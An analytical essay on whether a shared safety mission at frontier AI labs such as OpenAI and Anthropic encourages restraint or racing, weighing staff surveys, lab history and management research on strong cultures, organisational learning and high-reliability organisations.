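# Whether a shared mission makes AI labs safer or more dangerous

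## The two arguments and how to test them

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Many of their staff believe the technology could end in catastrophe, and some joined because of that belief. They think advanced AI is coming anyway and want careful people to build it. A shared mission is a purpose that most of an organisation's staff sincerely hold and use to justify what the organisation does. It is a special case of what management researchers call a strong culture, in which nearly everyone firmly holds the same norms and values, whatever those are.

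People who follow AI labs disagree about whether a shared mission makes them safer or more dangerous. Some argue that it allows a lab to hold back products, keep secrets and pause. Others argue that it makes racing (speeding up development because a rival might otherwise get ahead) feel like a duty and disagreement hard to voice.

Most of the evidence comes from four labs. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, split off from OpenAI in 2021 and sold shares to the public in November 2026. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, is Google's AI division and grew out of a London start-up. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, now belongs to his rocket company SpaceX.

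### Two statements of mission

OpenAI's 2018 Charter gives the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI wrote that it feared the last stretch before AGI might become a race that left too little time for safety work. It therefore promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would be settled case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. OpenAI also wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy alone would not be enough. A sincere employee could therefore cite the Charter to argue for either stepping aside or pushing ahead.

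OpenAI's 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the promise to assist and a cap on shareholders' returns among the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) compared the statements in OpenAI's annual tax filings and found that the 2024 version had shrunk to one sentence with no mention of safety. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, linked the loss of the word "safely" to the company's restructuring as a for-profit business. New principles that OpenAI issued in April 2026 leave out the promise to step aside, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. The 2018 Charter was still on the company's website in June, however. A company can easily revise a mission statement, so the wording is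 poor evidence of what its staff believe.

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports, based on several former employees' accounts, that Anthropic's seven founders, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders took safety too lightly and should not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Most of the early hires came from the AI safety community. Many also came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and came to see AI as one of the most serious neglected risks. In Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei says the company's purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". Like OpenAI's, this purpose includes building the technology. Anthropic uses the report to measure itself against five goals. Two are about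 safety, namely that someone solves the technical problems and that safe practice becomes universal and backed by law. The other three are about democracy and stability, prosperity, and a fair spread of the benefits.

### Four beliefs inside one mission

A mission like this bundles together four beliefs:

- Advanced AI could be catastrophic.
- It is coming soon, whoever builds it.
- It is better that our lab leads than that our rivals do.
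- Our leaders deserve our trust.

People can hold some of these without the others. The split at OpenAI shows this, because people who shared a mission drew opposite conclusions from it. Dario Amodei was the company's vice-president of research and a driving force behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, so he hardly doubted that powerful AI was coming, but he lost faith in the people in charge. 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* summarises, in Chinese, the findings of Kevin Roose of *The Atlantic*, who interviewed more than 150 people about the break. In 2017, two of OpenAI's leaders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, worked on a plan to raise money by auctioning rights to future AGI among governments, reasoning that states would eventually seize the technology. Amodei replied by email that the plan would worsen an arms race and destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy. OpenAI told *The Atlantic* that it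 had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. Later, during talks over a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, Amodei fought to protect the Charter's promise to assist a safer project. He wanted Microsoft to have no veto over a future sale of OpenAI, because a merger was the most likely way to keep that promise.

Anthropic now has critics of the same sort. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Nolan reports that they included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told her that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".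 These critics take the danger as seriously as anyone inside the company, but they deny that having Anthropic in the lead reduces it.

Trust in the leaders is also the belief that outsiders are least likely to share. More than three in four young Americans told pollsters that they do not trust Dario Amodei to act responsibly with AI, and about 70% said the same of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). The poll cannot show whether either man is trustworthy, and many respondents may know little about them. But it means that staff who trust their chief executive hold a view that most people of their own generation reject.

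### Why agreement might make a lab safer

The argument that a shared mission makes labs safer starts from the cost of restraint, meaning the profit a lab gives up when it forgoes or delays something for the sake of safety. Staff bear part of that cost because they own shares, and skilled researchers who dislike a decision can leave for a competitor. Staff who fear a catastrophe themselves will see withholding a model as the company doing its job. Anthropic screens for this attitude in a separate culture interview. One sample question is whether applicants would accept their shares becoming worthless if the company withheld a product because it could not guarantee the model's safety. 机器之心's *CEO还是“教主”？* (2026) credits the example to *Time* magazine. Applicants give up nothing by saying yes in an interview, so the question probably selects for people who know the right answer as well as people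 who mean it.

Agreement should also make leaks rarer. A lab can secure its servers, but researchers remember the important ideas, and little besides their own judgement stops them from sharing one with a friend at another company. Agreement also makes pauses enforceable. A chief executive who orders a pause cannot watch every experiment, but staff who accept the reason for the pause will stop without supervision and object when a colleague carries on.

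Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to write at length about AI catastrophe, gave an early full statement of this case. He wrote it in November 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked him what a good AGI project would look like. Yudkowsky (2022), in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, lists six requirements:

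- a chain of command that is trustworthy both on paper and in practice;
- "closure", the ability to keep research from getting out;
- security strong enough to stop spies;
- a credible commitment to the common good;
- an "alignment mindset", in which everyone on the project expects it to be terribly hard to make an AGI do what its builders intend;
- enough money, talent and computing power for a lead of a year or more over less cautious projects.

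Yudkowsky grades performance on each requirement, and the grades often depend on how many people agree, most clearly for closure. At the "token" grade, staff tolerate secrecy, but somebody always remarks that another lab will publish the idea in six months anyway, and a researcher who keeps quiet is moderately worse off for it. At the next grade, a group within the project understands why some results must stay secret and works in a closed silo with the leadership's approval. Closure becomes adequate only when "everyone on the project understands and agrees". He adds that if a project with adequate closure merges with a weaker one, the combined project gets the weaker one's grade. In this view, a lab is about as discreet as its least convinced members, which is why near-unanimity matters so much to him.

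He was this strict because he expected a period of at least a year in which a leading project would have an AGI but could not yet safely use it to stop others from building a dangerous one. He thought that anyone who obtained the code during that time could remove the safety measures and destroy the world, and that even leaked ideas might let a careless team finish with a tenth of the labour. Readers who find this scenario unlikely can still accept that secrecy and caution depend on agreement, though they will see less need for everyone to agree.

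Yudkowsky thought a mission was not enough. He dismissed commanders who were "vaguely nodding along" and mission statements about moral humility, and he judged that no existing project was adequate. In his adequate project, the technical leaders have a way ready to erase the disks if the board suddenly tries to release the AI to everyone, and the board accepts this. His version of the safety argument therefore requires leaders who deserve trust, not just staff who trust them, and precautions in case the leaders turn out not to deserve it.

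### Why agreement might make a lab more dangerous

The opposing argument starts from the same staff with the same fears. They reason that if AGI is coming soon whoever builds it, holding back only changes who gets there first. If their lab is more careful than the others, they conclude, every month of lead makes the world safer, and a delay gives that time to a worse lab. Staff who trust their leaders will then accept their word on which risks are worth taking and see outside checks as an obstacle to the good side. A researcher with doubts sees that intelligent colleagues who share her values have reached the opposite view, and she may well conclude that they know something she does not. If she leaves instead, agreement among the remaining staff increases. The staff of a rival lab have reasoned the same way about their own lab.

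Yudkowsky's own essay lends some support to this. He wrote that Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, had been trying to build up a safe lead until Elon Musk "started an openness fad and an arms race". This apparently refers to the founding of OpenAI, which Musk backed because he was worried about AI. Yudkowsky then suggested that a rich donor who wanted a serious safety project should take the OpenAI researchers who could pass screening and found a new organisation around them. Something close to that happened three years later, and it produced another competitor at the frontier, Anthropic. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the schism between OpenAI and Anthropic for a race-like dynamic towards ever more powerful models. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) opens by suggesting that generative AI might not have boomed so quickly without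 their rivalry. Both judgements are plausible, but neither separates the effect of sincere belief from that of money or the two chief executives' dislike of each other.

Anthropic answers that its presence changes how other labs compete. Its strategy, which it calls a race to the top, is to give rivals a reason to copy its safety practices by building AI carefully and still succeeding commercially. A spokesperson repeated this to Nolan in November 2026. If rivals do copy those practices, a new lab at the frontier can reduce the danger even while it speeds up development.

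The two arguments draw on the four beliefs in different ways.

| Belief | In the argument for safety | In the argument for danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI could be catastrophic | Essential: the reason to give anything up | Turns a commercial race into a moral one, though labs can race without it |
| It is coming soon, whoever builds it | Explains why cautious people should build it at all; restraint does not require it | Essential: otherwise waiting would cost little |
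| Better that we lead than our rivals | Supports secrecy, but counts against pausing alone | Essential: the reason speed looks like safety |
| Our leaders deserve our trust | Helps when leaders order a pause; gets in the way when staff have to demand one | Essential: the reason doubters defer |

A lab whose staff agreed only about the danger would fit the safety argument well, and the danger argument would barely apply to it. The difficult case is a lab whose staff hold all four beliefs. There the two arguments lead to different predictions depending on what the lab would have to give up to show restraint. Its staff should be willing to give up money but much less willing to give up the lead, because they believe the lead protects everyone.

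### How far staff agree

The best public figures on staff beliefs come from Anthropic. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked the company's employees and US adults mostly the same questions in August 2026. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of those staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. The two groups had similar views on what AI could already do, and in both, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

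Some of the gap comes from differences in method. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박, 2026), a detailed Korean summary, describes both surveys. The staff survey was an unweighted internal poll with 1,334 responses from all departments, roughly a quarter of the headcount that Nolan reports for November. The public survey questioned 10,980 members of an opt-in online panel. Members of the public could answer "don't know", and the researchers excluded those answers, which made up 12 to 21% of responses depending on the question. Employees could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. When the pollster asked a new public sample in September, the 39% had risen to 44%. None of this comes close to explaining a gap of about 50 points.

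A shared mission requires much more than a shared forecast. The Nobel question covers only half of one of the four beliefs. It measures whether staff expect powerful AI soon, but not whether they think it would arrive just as fast without Anthropic. The published findings do not cover how many staff fear a catastrophe, want Anthropic to lead or trust Dario Amodei. There is also no comparable poll from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI, so the 91% may be typical of anyone who works closely with frontier models. The authors attribute the gap largely to different experience of what AI can do.

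The only evidence about the beliefs the poll missed is testimony. Three former employees and two other people who know the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew past 5,000 people. 机器之心 relays a blunter claim, that many newer staff do not accept the founders' values. Its only sources are an anonymous investor and the blogger who spoke to him, and Anthropic has not confirmed it. Nolan's account is believable because growth on that scale would weaken most cultures, but nobody has published figures on how much Anthropic's has changed.

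### Four questions for every case

There are no direct measures of belief, so the evidence has to come from what labs did when following the mission meant giving something up. The same four questions apply to each such episode, at any lab.

1. What did the lab give up? A promise costs nothing until its condition comes true, and OpenAI's pledge to assist a safer rival never cost it anything. Lost revenue, a cancelled contract or a later release date does count. It also matters whether the lab gave up money or its position relative to rivals, since the two arguments part company there.

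2. Did shared belief cause it? The case is stronger if staff pressed for the decision, or if leaders could not have carried it out without their consent. It is weaker if a lab with no such mission did the same thing at about the same time.

3. What else could explain it? Legal exposure, government pressure, a shortage of computing power and the wish to look responsible before a share sale can all produce something that resembles conscience. So can personal feeling: some of the former employees who described Anthropic's founding to Nolan mentioned the conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei as well as safety.

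4. How did the lab treat people who disagreed? Dissent can take the form of an argument inside the company, a public statement or a resignation. What counts is whether the dissenters kept their jobs, their shares and their freedom to speak, and whether anyone changed course because of them.

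## What research on firms says about strong cultures

Management researchers have studied strong cultures since the 1980s, mostly in large American companies and nearly always to see how culture affects profit or growth. Their work is relevant to AI labs because the mechanisms they describe, such as pressure from colleagues and selective hiring, do not depend on what a company makes.

### Culture as a means of control

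A company can control its staff formally, through rules, targets and supervisors. It can also rely on norms, which *Leading by Leveraging Culture* (Chatman, 2003) defines as shared standards for judging whether behaviour is appropriate. Rules need supervisors to enforce them, whereas norms are enforced by the approval or disapproval of colleagues, who are often present when no supervisor is.

In 1989 O'Reilly compared strong-culture companies to cults and religious organisations, and argued that they all build commitment with similar techniques. Members commit themselves in small steps, leaders give the work a meaning, fellow members send consistent signals, and rewards include recognition as well as money. These techniques can serve almost any purpose, from hand-washing in a hospital to obedience in a sect.

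O'Reilly and Chatman set out the general theory of culture as social control in 1996. Researchers in this tradition claim three benefits for a strong culture: peers control behaviour that managers never see, aligned goals let people handle a surprise without waiting for instructions, and people work harder for a purpose they regard as their own. The case for a shared mission in AI labs depends on all three.

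Researchers have had trouble defining a "strong" culture. Chatman and O'Reilly complained in a 2016 review, *Paradigm lost*, that researchers could not agree on how to define or measure culture. They proposed describing norms by their content (what people consider important), consensus (how widely they share it) and intensity (how strongly they feel about it, for instance whether they would rebuke a colleague). Chatman, Caldwell and colleagues (2014), in *Parsing organizational culture*, describe companies that have only one of the last two. If departments care intensely about different norms, the company consists of "warring factions". If everyone knows what top management values but nobody cares much about it, the culture is "vacuous". A lab with either problem could still publish an inspiring mission. The poll of Anthropic's staff measured agreement about a forecast, so it doesn't show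 whether they share norms or how strongly they would defend them.

Chatman's 2003 article adds that a company should settle its strategy before shaping its culture, because the culture has to serve the strategy. If a lab's strategy is to stay at the frontier, a culture that succeeds by this standard will help it stay there, even if the mission statement recommends caution.

### Steadier profits in calm industries

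In 2002 Jesper Sørensen asked whether companies with strong cultures perform more reliably, rather than better on average. He used data from John Kotter and James Heskett's study of 207 large American companies, in which officers of rival firms rated each company's culture. The raters considered whether the company's managers often spoke of its "style" or way of doing things, whether it had published its values and pressed managers to follow them, and whether its policies had outlasted individual chief executives. Sørensen compared these ratings with how much return on investment and cash flow varied from 1979 to 1984 at firms in 18 markets.

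Companies with stronger cultures had steadier returns. Sørensen's statistical model works with the logarithm of the variance, so turning a coefficient back into a percentage takes an exponential. One standard deviation of culture strength was 0.794 points on the rating scale, and the coefficient was −0.437 per point:

exp(0.794 × −0.437) = exp(−0.347) ≈ 0.71

A company one standard deviation above an otherwise similar company in culture strength therefore had about 29% less variance. Because variance squares every deviation, the typical swing was about 16% smaller.

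The benefit faded as industries became more volatile. It was indistinguishable from zero at about 1.2 on Sørensen's volatility index for return on investment, and at about 1.5 for cash flow. He had also predicted that strong cultures would lower average performance in volatile industries by making companies slow to change course, but he did not find this. Chatman and colleagues say he found weaker results in turbulent environments, but his evidence supports only the loss of an advantage.

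The ratings are the weakest part of the study. They come from executives at rival firms, who see a company's reputation, and steady results may themselves give a company a reputation for having a settled way of doing things. Sørensen acknowledged that the ratings do not directly measure how much people inside the company agree.

### Why agreement can stop an organisation learning

A simulation in March's (1991) *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* suggests why the advantage might disappear when conditions change. March distinguished exploitation, refining what an organisation already does, from exploration, searching for something better. Exploitation brings results sooner and more predictably. Organisations that learn from experience therefore tend to do more and more of it, even when this harms them in the long run.

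March's simulated world consists of 30 facts, each of which is either 1 or −1. Fifty members, who never observe the facts directly, start with random beliefs about them, including some blanks. The organisation also has a "code", its official set of beliefs, which starts out blank. In every round, a member who differs from the code on a fact adopts the code's belief with a fixed probability, which March calls the socialisation rate. The code also moves towards the majority view among members whose beliefs match more of the facts than the code does.

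Eventually all the members and the organisation's code of beliefs agree, sometimes on falsehoods, and learning stops. March found that the organisation ended up knowing more when its members conformed slowly. It did best when the code also learned quickly, because the code can only learn from members who deviate from it. If one member is right about a fact while the code is wrong, a socialisation rate of 0.9 leaves a 1% chance (0.1 × 0.1) that she still holds her view after two rounds. At a rate of 0.1, the chance is 81% (0.9 × 0.9) after two rounds and still about 35% after ten, which gives the organisation more time to notice that she is right.

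March then simulated a changing world by giving each fact a 2% chance of flipping in each round. With a fixed membership, the code's accuracy rose at first and then fell to the level of guessing, because everyone had come to agree and there was nobody left to learn from. This collapse did not happen when each member had a 10% chance per round of leaving and being replaced by a newcomer. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they brought different beliefs. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, a later extension of the simulation, also found that a little turnover reduces the damage from heavy socialisation. March warned that recruits who already resembled the code would be much less useful, and Anthropic's culture interview, if it works as intended, selects recruits of that kind.

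An experiment can show researchers at an AI lab that a training method fails, however many of their colleagues believe in it. But researchers get much less feedback on whether rivals would have built the same system anyway, or whether their own lab's lead makes a catastrophe less likely. The case for racing depends on beliefs about these two questions, and March's model fits those beliefs better than it fits technical ones.

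The same paper also models competition for first place. If ten equally good organisations compete, each has a 10% chance of winning. If one of them always performs exactly at the average while the other nine still vary, it wins only when all nine do worse than average, which has a probability of 0.5^9, or about 0.2%. Its chance of finishing last also falls to 0.2%. March's own simulations, which cover less extreme cases, also show that with many competitors, reliability makes an organisation less likely to come last but also less likely to come first. With a single rival, the organisation with the better average is favoured, regardless of variability. A lab that wants to avoid disaster and stay ahead of several rivals may therefore find that habits that help with one goal hurt the other.

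### What the staff agree about

Chatman and colleagues doubted that agreement on norms has to produce uniform behaviour. At the chip maker Intel, for example, a strong norm of "constructive confrontation" required people to argue, and an outsider could mistake the arguing for a sign of a weak culture. Chatman and colleagues also suspected that Kotter and Heskett's data, which Sørensen used, mixed companies that valued conformity with companies that valued experimentation. That would have made Sørensen's results harder to interpret.

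In 2009, researchers asked graduates of three West Coast business schools who worked for large American technology companies to sort 54 statements, such as "fast moving" and "being precise", into nine categories according to how well they described their employer. The researchers measured consensus by how closely colleagues' rankings matched. They also identified six broad norms in the answers and scored how intensely each company held one of them, adaptability. They then followed the finances of 39 companies until 2012.

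Consensus helped companies with a strong adaptability norm and tended to hurt those with a weak one. Calculated from the published coefficients, with every quantity in standard deviations, the effect of consensus on revenue is roughly 0.02 plus 0.20 times the adaptability score. More consensus therefore went with higher revenue at companies one standard deviation above average on adaptability (0.22) and lower revenue at those one standard deviation below (−0.18). For net income, the corresponding effects are 0.65 and 0.05, so a weak adaptability norm roughly cancelled the benefit of consensus without reversing it. Companies that prized adaptability but agreed on little else had the lowest revenue and net income of all.

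This result offers only limited encouragement to a lab that combines a firm mission with open argument, because of how the researchers defined adaptability. A company's score rose if its staff described it as risk-taking and fast-moving, and fell if they described it as predictable, rule-oriented or careful. Agreement was therefore linked to the largest financial gains at companies whose own employees considered them less careful. Being less careful may be a sensible trade for a software firm seeking revenue, but it is a poor model for a lab whose mistakes could be irreversible. The study is also small, covers a single industry over three years, and cannot establish causation, as Chatman and colleagues acknowledge.

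A larger survey gave mixed results. Kotrba, Gillespie and colleagues (2012), in *Do consistent corporate cultures have better business performance?*, analysed answers from 88,879 people at 137 public companies. They asked employees how far their company agreed on values and coordinated its work, a trait they call consistency. Consistency had a more positive relationship with sales growth, and with market value relative to book value, at companies that also scored highly on adaptability, staff involvement or mission. The reverse was true for return on assets (profit relative to what a company owns). "Mission" in this survey means clear goals and direction, so a company could score highly without any moral purpose. Kotrba worked for the consultancy behind the survey, which had a commercial interest in showing that culture matters.

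In 2015, the economists Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales studied whether the values a company professes matter. *Strong Corporate Culture Leads to Strong Performance*, a summary of their work by the University of Chicago's business school, reports that professed values appeared irrelevant, but companies performed better when employees saw their top managers as trustworthy and ethical. It also reports that publicly traded companies were less able to sustain integrity, and that traditional measures of corporate governance seemed to make little difference.

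This is a reason to give OpenAI's Charter and Anthropic's statement of purpose less weight than what staff have seen their leaders do. It does not settle whether trust in leaders makes a lab safer. Staff may think better of their leaders because the company is doing well, and they can trust leaders who do not deserve it. The difference between public and private companies matters for Anthropic now that it is listed on the stock market, though it is too early to see any effect.

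### Why cultures last

Recent research suggests that a company's early culture tends to persist. In *Set in Stone*, Li, Liu and colleagues scored the cultures of 6,917 companies between 2002 and 2021 by searching transcripts of executives' earnings calls with investors for words related to innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork. Lasting differences between companies accounted for 86% of the variation in the scores, and differences between chief executives for 13%. Among chief executives who had moved from one company to another, the figures were up to 95% and 1%. A company's score when it listed on the stock market also predicted its later scores, even when its founders were no longer chief executives or directors, though the link then weakened somewhat over time.

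Selection helps to explain this. Li and colleagues examined 2,942 changes of chief executive and found that new chief executives whose values did not fit the company were more likely to be gone within three years. Employees whose values fitted badly were also more likely to leave. Their evidence on individual values is crude, because they inferred chief executives' attitudes to risk from the national origins of their surnames. At Uber, the ride-hailing company, Dara Khosrowshahi replaced the founder, Travis Kalanick, as chief executive and conceded a year later that changing its aggressive culture was taking far longer than he had hoped.

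The values companies express to investors are proclaimed values, the kind that Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales found irrelevant to performance. Li and colleagues checked their results against employees' reviews on the website Glassdoor and again found that culture persisted, with little change around the time companies listed on the stock market. This need not contradict the finding that public companies struggle to sustain integrity, because the culture score adds five values together. A company could in principle lose some integrity, gain some innovation and keep the same total. The study therefore gives more reason to think that an AI lab's founding culture will last than that its concern for safety will.

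### When disagreement is useful

Two sets of economic models show more exactly how a company gains and loses when its people agree. Eric Van den Steen's 2010 work treats culture as shared beliefs about the best way of doing things. In his models, managers and employees can disagree even when nobody has private information, and each expects to be right. Li and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that shared beliefs lead to more delegation, less monitoring, more satisfied employees and more effort. But in Van den Steen's analysis, people who agree also gather less information.

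A made-up example shows both effects. A lab must choose between two safety methods, A and B, of which only one works. The manager is 80% sure that it is A. An employee who shares her opinion would also choose A, so she is happy to let him decide. An employee who is 80% sure of B would choose B, which she thinks has a 20% chance of working, so she orders him to use A. Suppose that either employee values success at 100, and that success requires hard work, which he values at −50. The expected value of working hard on A is then 0.8 × 100 − 50 = 30 for the employee who agrees with her and 0.2 × 100 − 50 = −30 for the one who disagrees, so only the first works hard.

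Now suppose the lab can pay 30 for a test that reveals which method works. Knowing the answer, either employee would gain 100 − 50 = 50, before the cost of the test. The employee who agrees already expects 30, so he values the test at 20 and would skip it. The employee who disagrees currently expects nothing, because he will not work on A, so he values the test at 50 and pushes for it. If each method in fact has an even chance of working, skipping the test is a mistake, because the agreeing employee's true expected gain is 0.5 × 100 − 50 = 0 without it and 50 − 30 = 20 with it.

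An employee and manager who share a belief will feel that they work well together even if the belief is wrong, because they use it to judge their prospects. High morale in a mission-driven lab is therefore weak evidence that the mission's assumptions are correct. Van den Steen also explains how such agreement arises. People join and stay with managers who think as they do, and shared experience brings their beliefs closer together, while beliefs at different companies drift apart.

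*Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2005) models a decision-maker who sees the evidence and chooses a project, and an implementer who must carry it out without seeing the evidence. Each may have a personal favourite. The project succeeds only if the decision-maker chooses well and the implementer works at it. Landier and colleagues find that some disagreement between the two can prevent bad decisions, because the decision-maker has to consider how the implementer will respond.

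Suppose she can order either a launch or a round of fixes, and the evidence favours each equally often. With full effort, the option the evidence favours succeeds 80% of the time and the other 40%. Less effort lowers both chances in proportion. She values a successful launch at 100 and a successful round of fixes at 70.

When the evidence favours fixes, her choice depends on the implementer. A loyal implementer, who shares her taste for launches, would put only 60% effort into fixes. She expects 0.8 × 0.6 × 70 = 33.6 from fixes and 0.4 × 100 = 40 from a launch, so she launches against the evidence. An implementer who prefers fixes would put 60% effort into a launch and full effort into fixes. She then expects 24 from a launch and 56 from fixes, so she orders the fixes. When the evidence favours a launch, she expects 48 from a launch with this second implementer and 28 from fixes, so she launches.

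| Implementer | Effort on a launch | Effort on fixes | What she orders | Projects that succeed |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Loyal | 100% | 60% | Always a launch | 60% |
| Moderate dissenter | 60% | 100% | Whatever the evidence favours | 64% |
| Stubborn dissenter | 30% | 100% | Always fixes | 60% |

The moderate dissenter produces the best results even though he works less hard on launches. The stubborn one resists launches so much that his boss never orders one, even when the evidence supports it. Landier and colleagues find that disagreement also makes orders more believable. An implementer whose boss always launches learns nothing from the order and can expect a 60% chance of success at full effort. If he knows that his boss has to heed the evidence, he can infer from an order to launch that the chance is 80%, so he has more reason to work.

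In an AI lab, a safety mission could create this check if researchers hold it more firmly than leaders who face investors and rivals. The leaders would then need good evidence to persuade researchers to carry out a risky launch properly. But if the mission also teaches staff to trust their leaders' judgement of risk, they become loyal implementers and the check disappears. The check also depends on leaders needing the researchers' cooperation. Researchers have little influence if the lab can easily replace them or if their work does not affect the launch.

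### Steady profits and safety

Almost all of this research measures financial performance, and a company can earn steady profits while running a small risk of disaster. A lab with a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe would have a 94% chance of avoiding one over a six-year period like the one Sørensen studied, and its accounts might look excellent throughout. Variance in returns also reflects unexpectedly good years as well as bad ones, whereas safety concerns only harm. Much of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the company, so even a complete record of its losses would understate the damage.

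The mechanisms in these studies apply to AI labs better than the results do. Colleagues can enforce caution where managers cannot see, and they can discourage doubts in the same way. Frontier AI changes too fast for a lab to count on the reliability that Sørensen found in firms with strong cultures in stable industries. A norm of checking one another's work should be less prone to the problem March described than a shared belief that the lab must stay ahead, because people can all follow the norm and still reach different conclusions. Studies of accidents in organisations that run dangerous technology offer a more direct test of whether such norms improve safety.

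## Strong cultures in organisations that run dangerous technology

Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether the right culture can keep a hazardous technology safe. The optimists study high-reliability organisations, which run such technology with very few serious accidents. The pessimists reply that the people behind some of the worst accidents were committed and well trained too.

### Why a deckhand can stop the flying

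In 1984 three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying workplaces where people did dangerous work every day but seldom had accidents (Flight Safety Australia, *Safety in mind*). These included air traffic control, electricity grids and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes what they saw on the carriers.

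An aircraft carrier's crew launches and lands jets on one short deck, close to fuel and live weapons. Many of the sailors are about 20, and almost the whole crew changes every 40 months. The ship is formally a steep military hierarchy, but during flight operations even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has the right and the duty to suspend flying if he sees a danger. His superiors may criticise his judgement later, but they do not penalise him for being wrong, and they often congratulate him in public if he is right.

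The crew also check one another constantly. A landing jet hooks a steel cable, and sailors set four engines by hand so that the cable pulls with the right force for the aircraft's weight. Too high a setting can tear the hook off, while one that is too low can let the jet roll off the end of the deck. Up to a dozen people around the ship listen as the crew call out and repeat the settings. By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 of these landings on the carrier Enterprise, which required about a million settings, with no recorded error that led to the loss of an aircraft. Veterans estimated that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious errors in 20 years.

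*Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (Weick, 1987) explains why a hierarchy can safely give its staff so much discretion. An organisation can use training, stories and shared standards to teach everyone to reason from the same premises, then leave the decision to whoever is closest to the problem. A sailor who shares the captain's idea of a safe landing will stop roughly the landings the captain would have stopped. This is the best theoretical support for the claim that staff with a shared mission can enforce a pause without supervision.

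Carrier crews share a fairly narrow set of premises. They agree on what a normal landing looks like and on everyone's duty to speak up, but they argue about much else. Officers from different units negotiate the next day's flying plan and appeal to a superior only if they reach an impasse, which is rare. Newly arrived officers question established routines, while long-serving petty officers defend them. Rochlin and colleagues think the turnover of officers makes the ship safer because it forces the crew to keep teaching and re-examining their procedures. March's simulated organisations benefited from newcomers for a similar reason.

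The same navy was much worse at stopping itself from going to sea unprepared. Rochlin and colleagues called it a "can-do" organisation that was reluctant to admit it wasn't ready until the situation was already dangerous. The navy cut training on one carrier by two weeks to save money, so the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, which visibly raised the risk to people and equipment. Deckhands' right to halt a landing did not prevent this. Similarly, researchers at an AI lab might readily stop a dangerous experiment without questioning the schedule for the next model.

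Culture is also not the only reason flying became safer. The US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia, but over those decades it also introduced angled decks and better landing systems. The Berkeley group chose its cases because they had good records. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on this research, adds that the original studies covered only parts of larger organisations, such as flight operations, and that these parts may not represent the whole.

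### Normal accidents and the nuclear arsenal

The pessimists' theory comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose 1984 book *Normal Accidents* argues that serious accidents are eventually inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets parts interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see, and tight coupling means that one failure sets off the next before anyone can intervene. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) recounts the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open and the instruments gave confusing, partly contradictory readings, so the operators acted on a false picture of the reactor.

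Perrow also thought that complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled ones need drilled obedience. Weick's shared premises were a way to get both at once, but Perrow doubted that any organisation could do so reliably.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the US nuclear arsenal. He chose it partly because it should have favoured the optimists' theory. The military had ample money, strict discipline and constant training, and its leaders had good reason to fear an accident. But he found a series of close calls in formerly classified archives.

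One of them took place in January 1968 near Thule, a US air base in Greenland. A radar there scanned for Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. If the base lost contact, commanders would need to know whether an attack had destroyed it or a cable had failed, so the Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling overhead to check. Sensors at the base would also signal a nuclear explosion. The bomber carried four hydrogen bombs. A fire broke out after someone put seat cushions near a heating vent, the crew bailed out, and the aircraft crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

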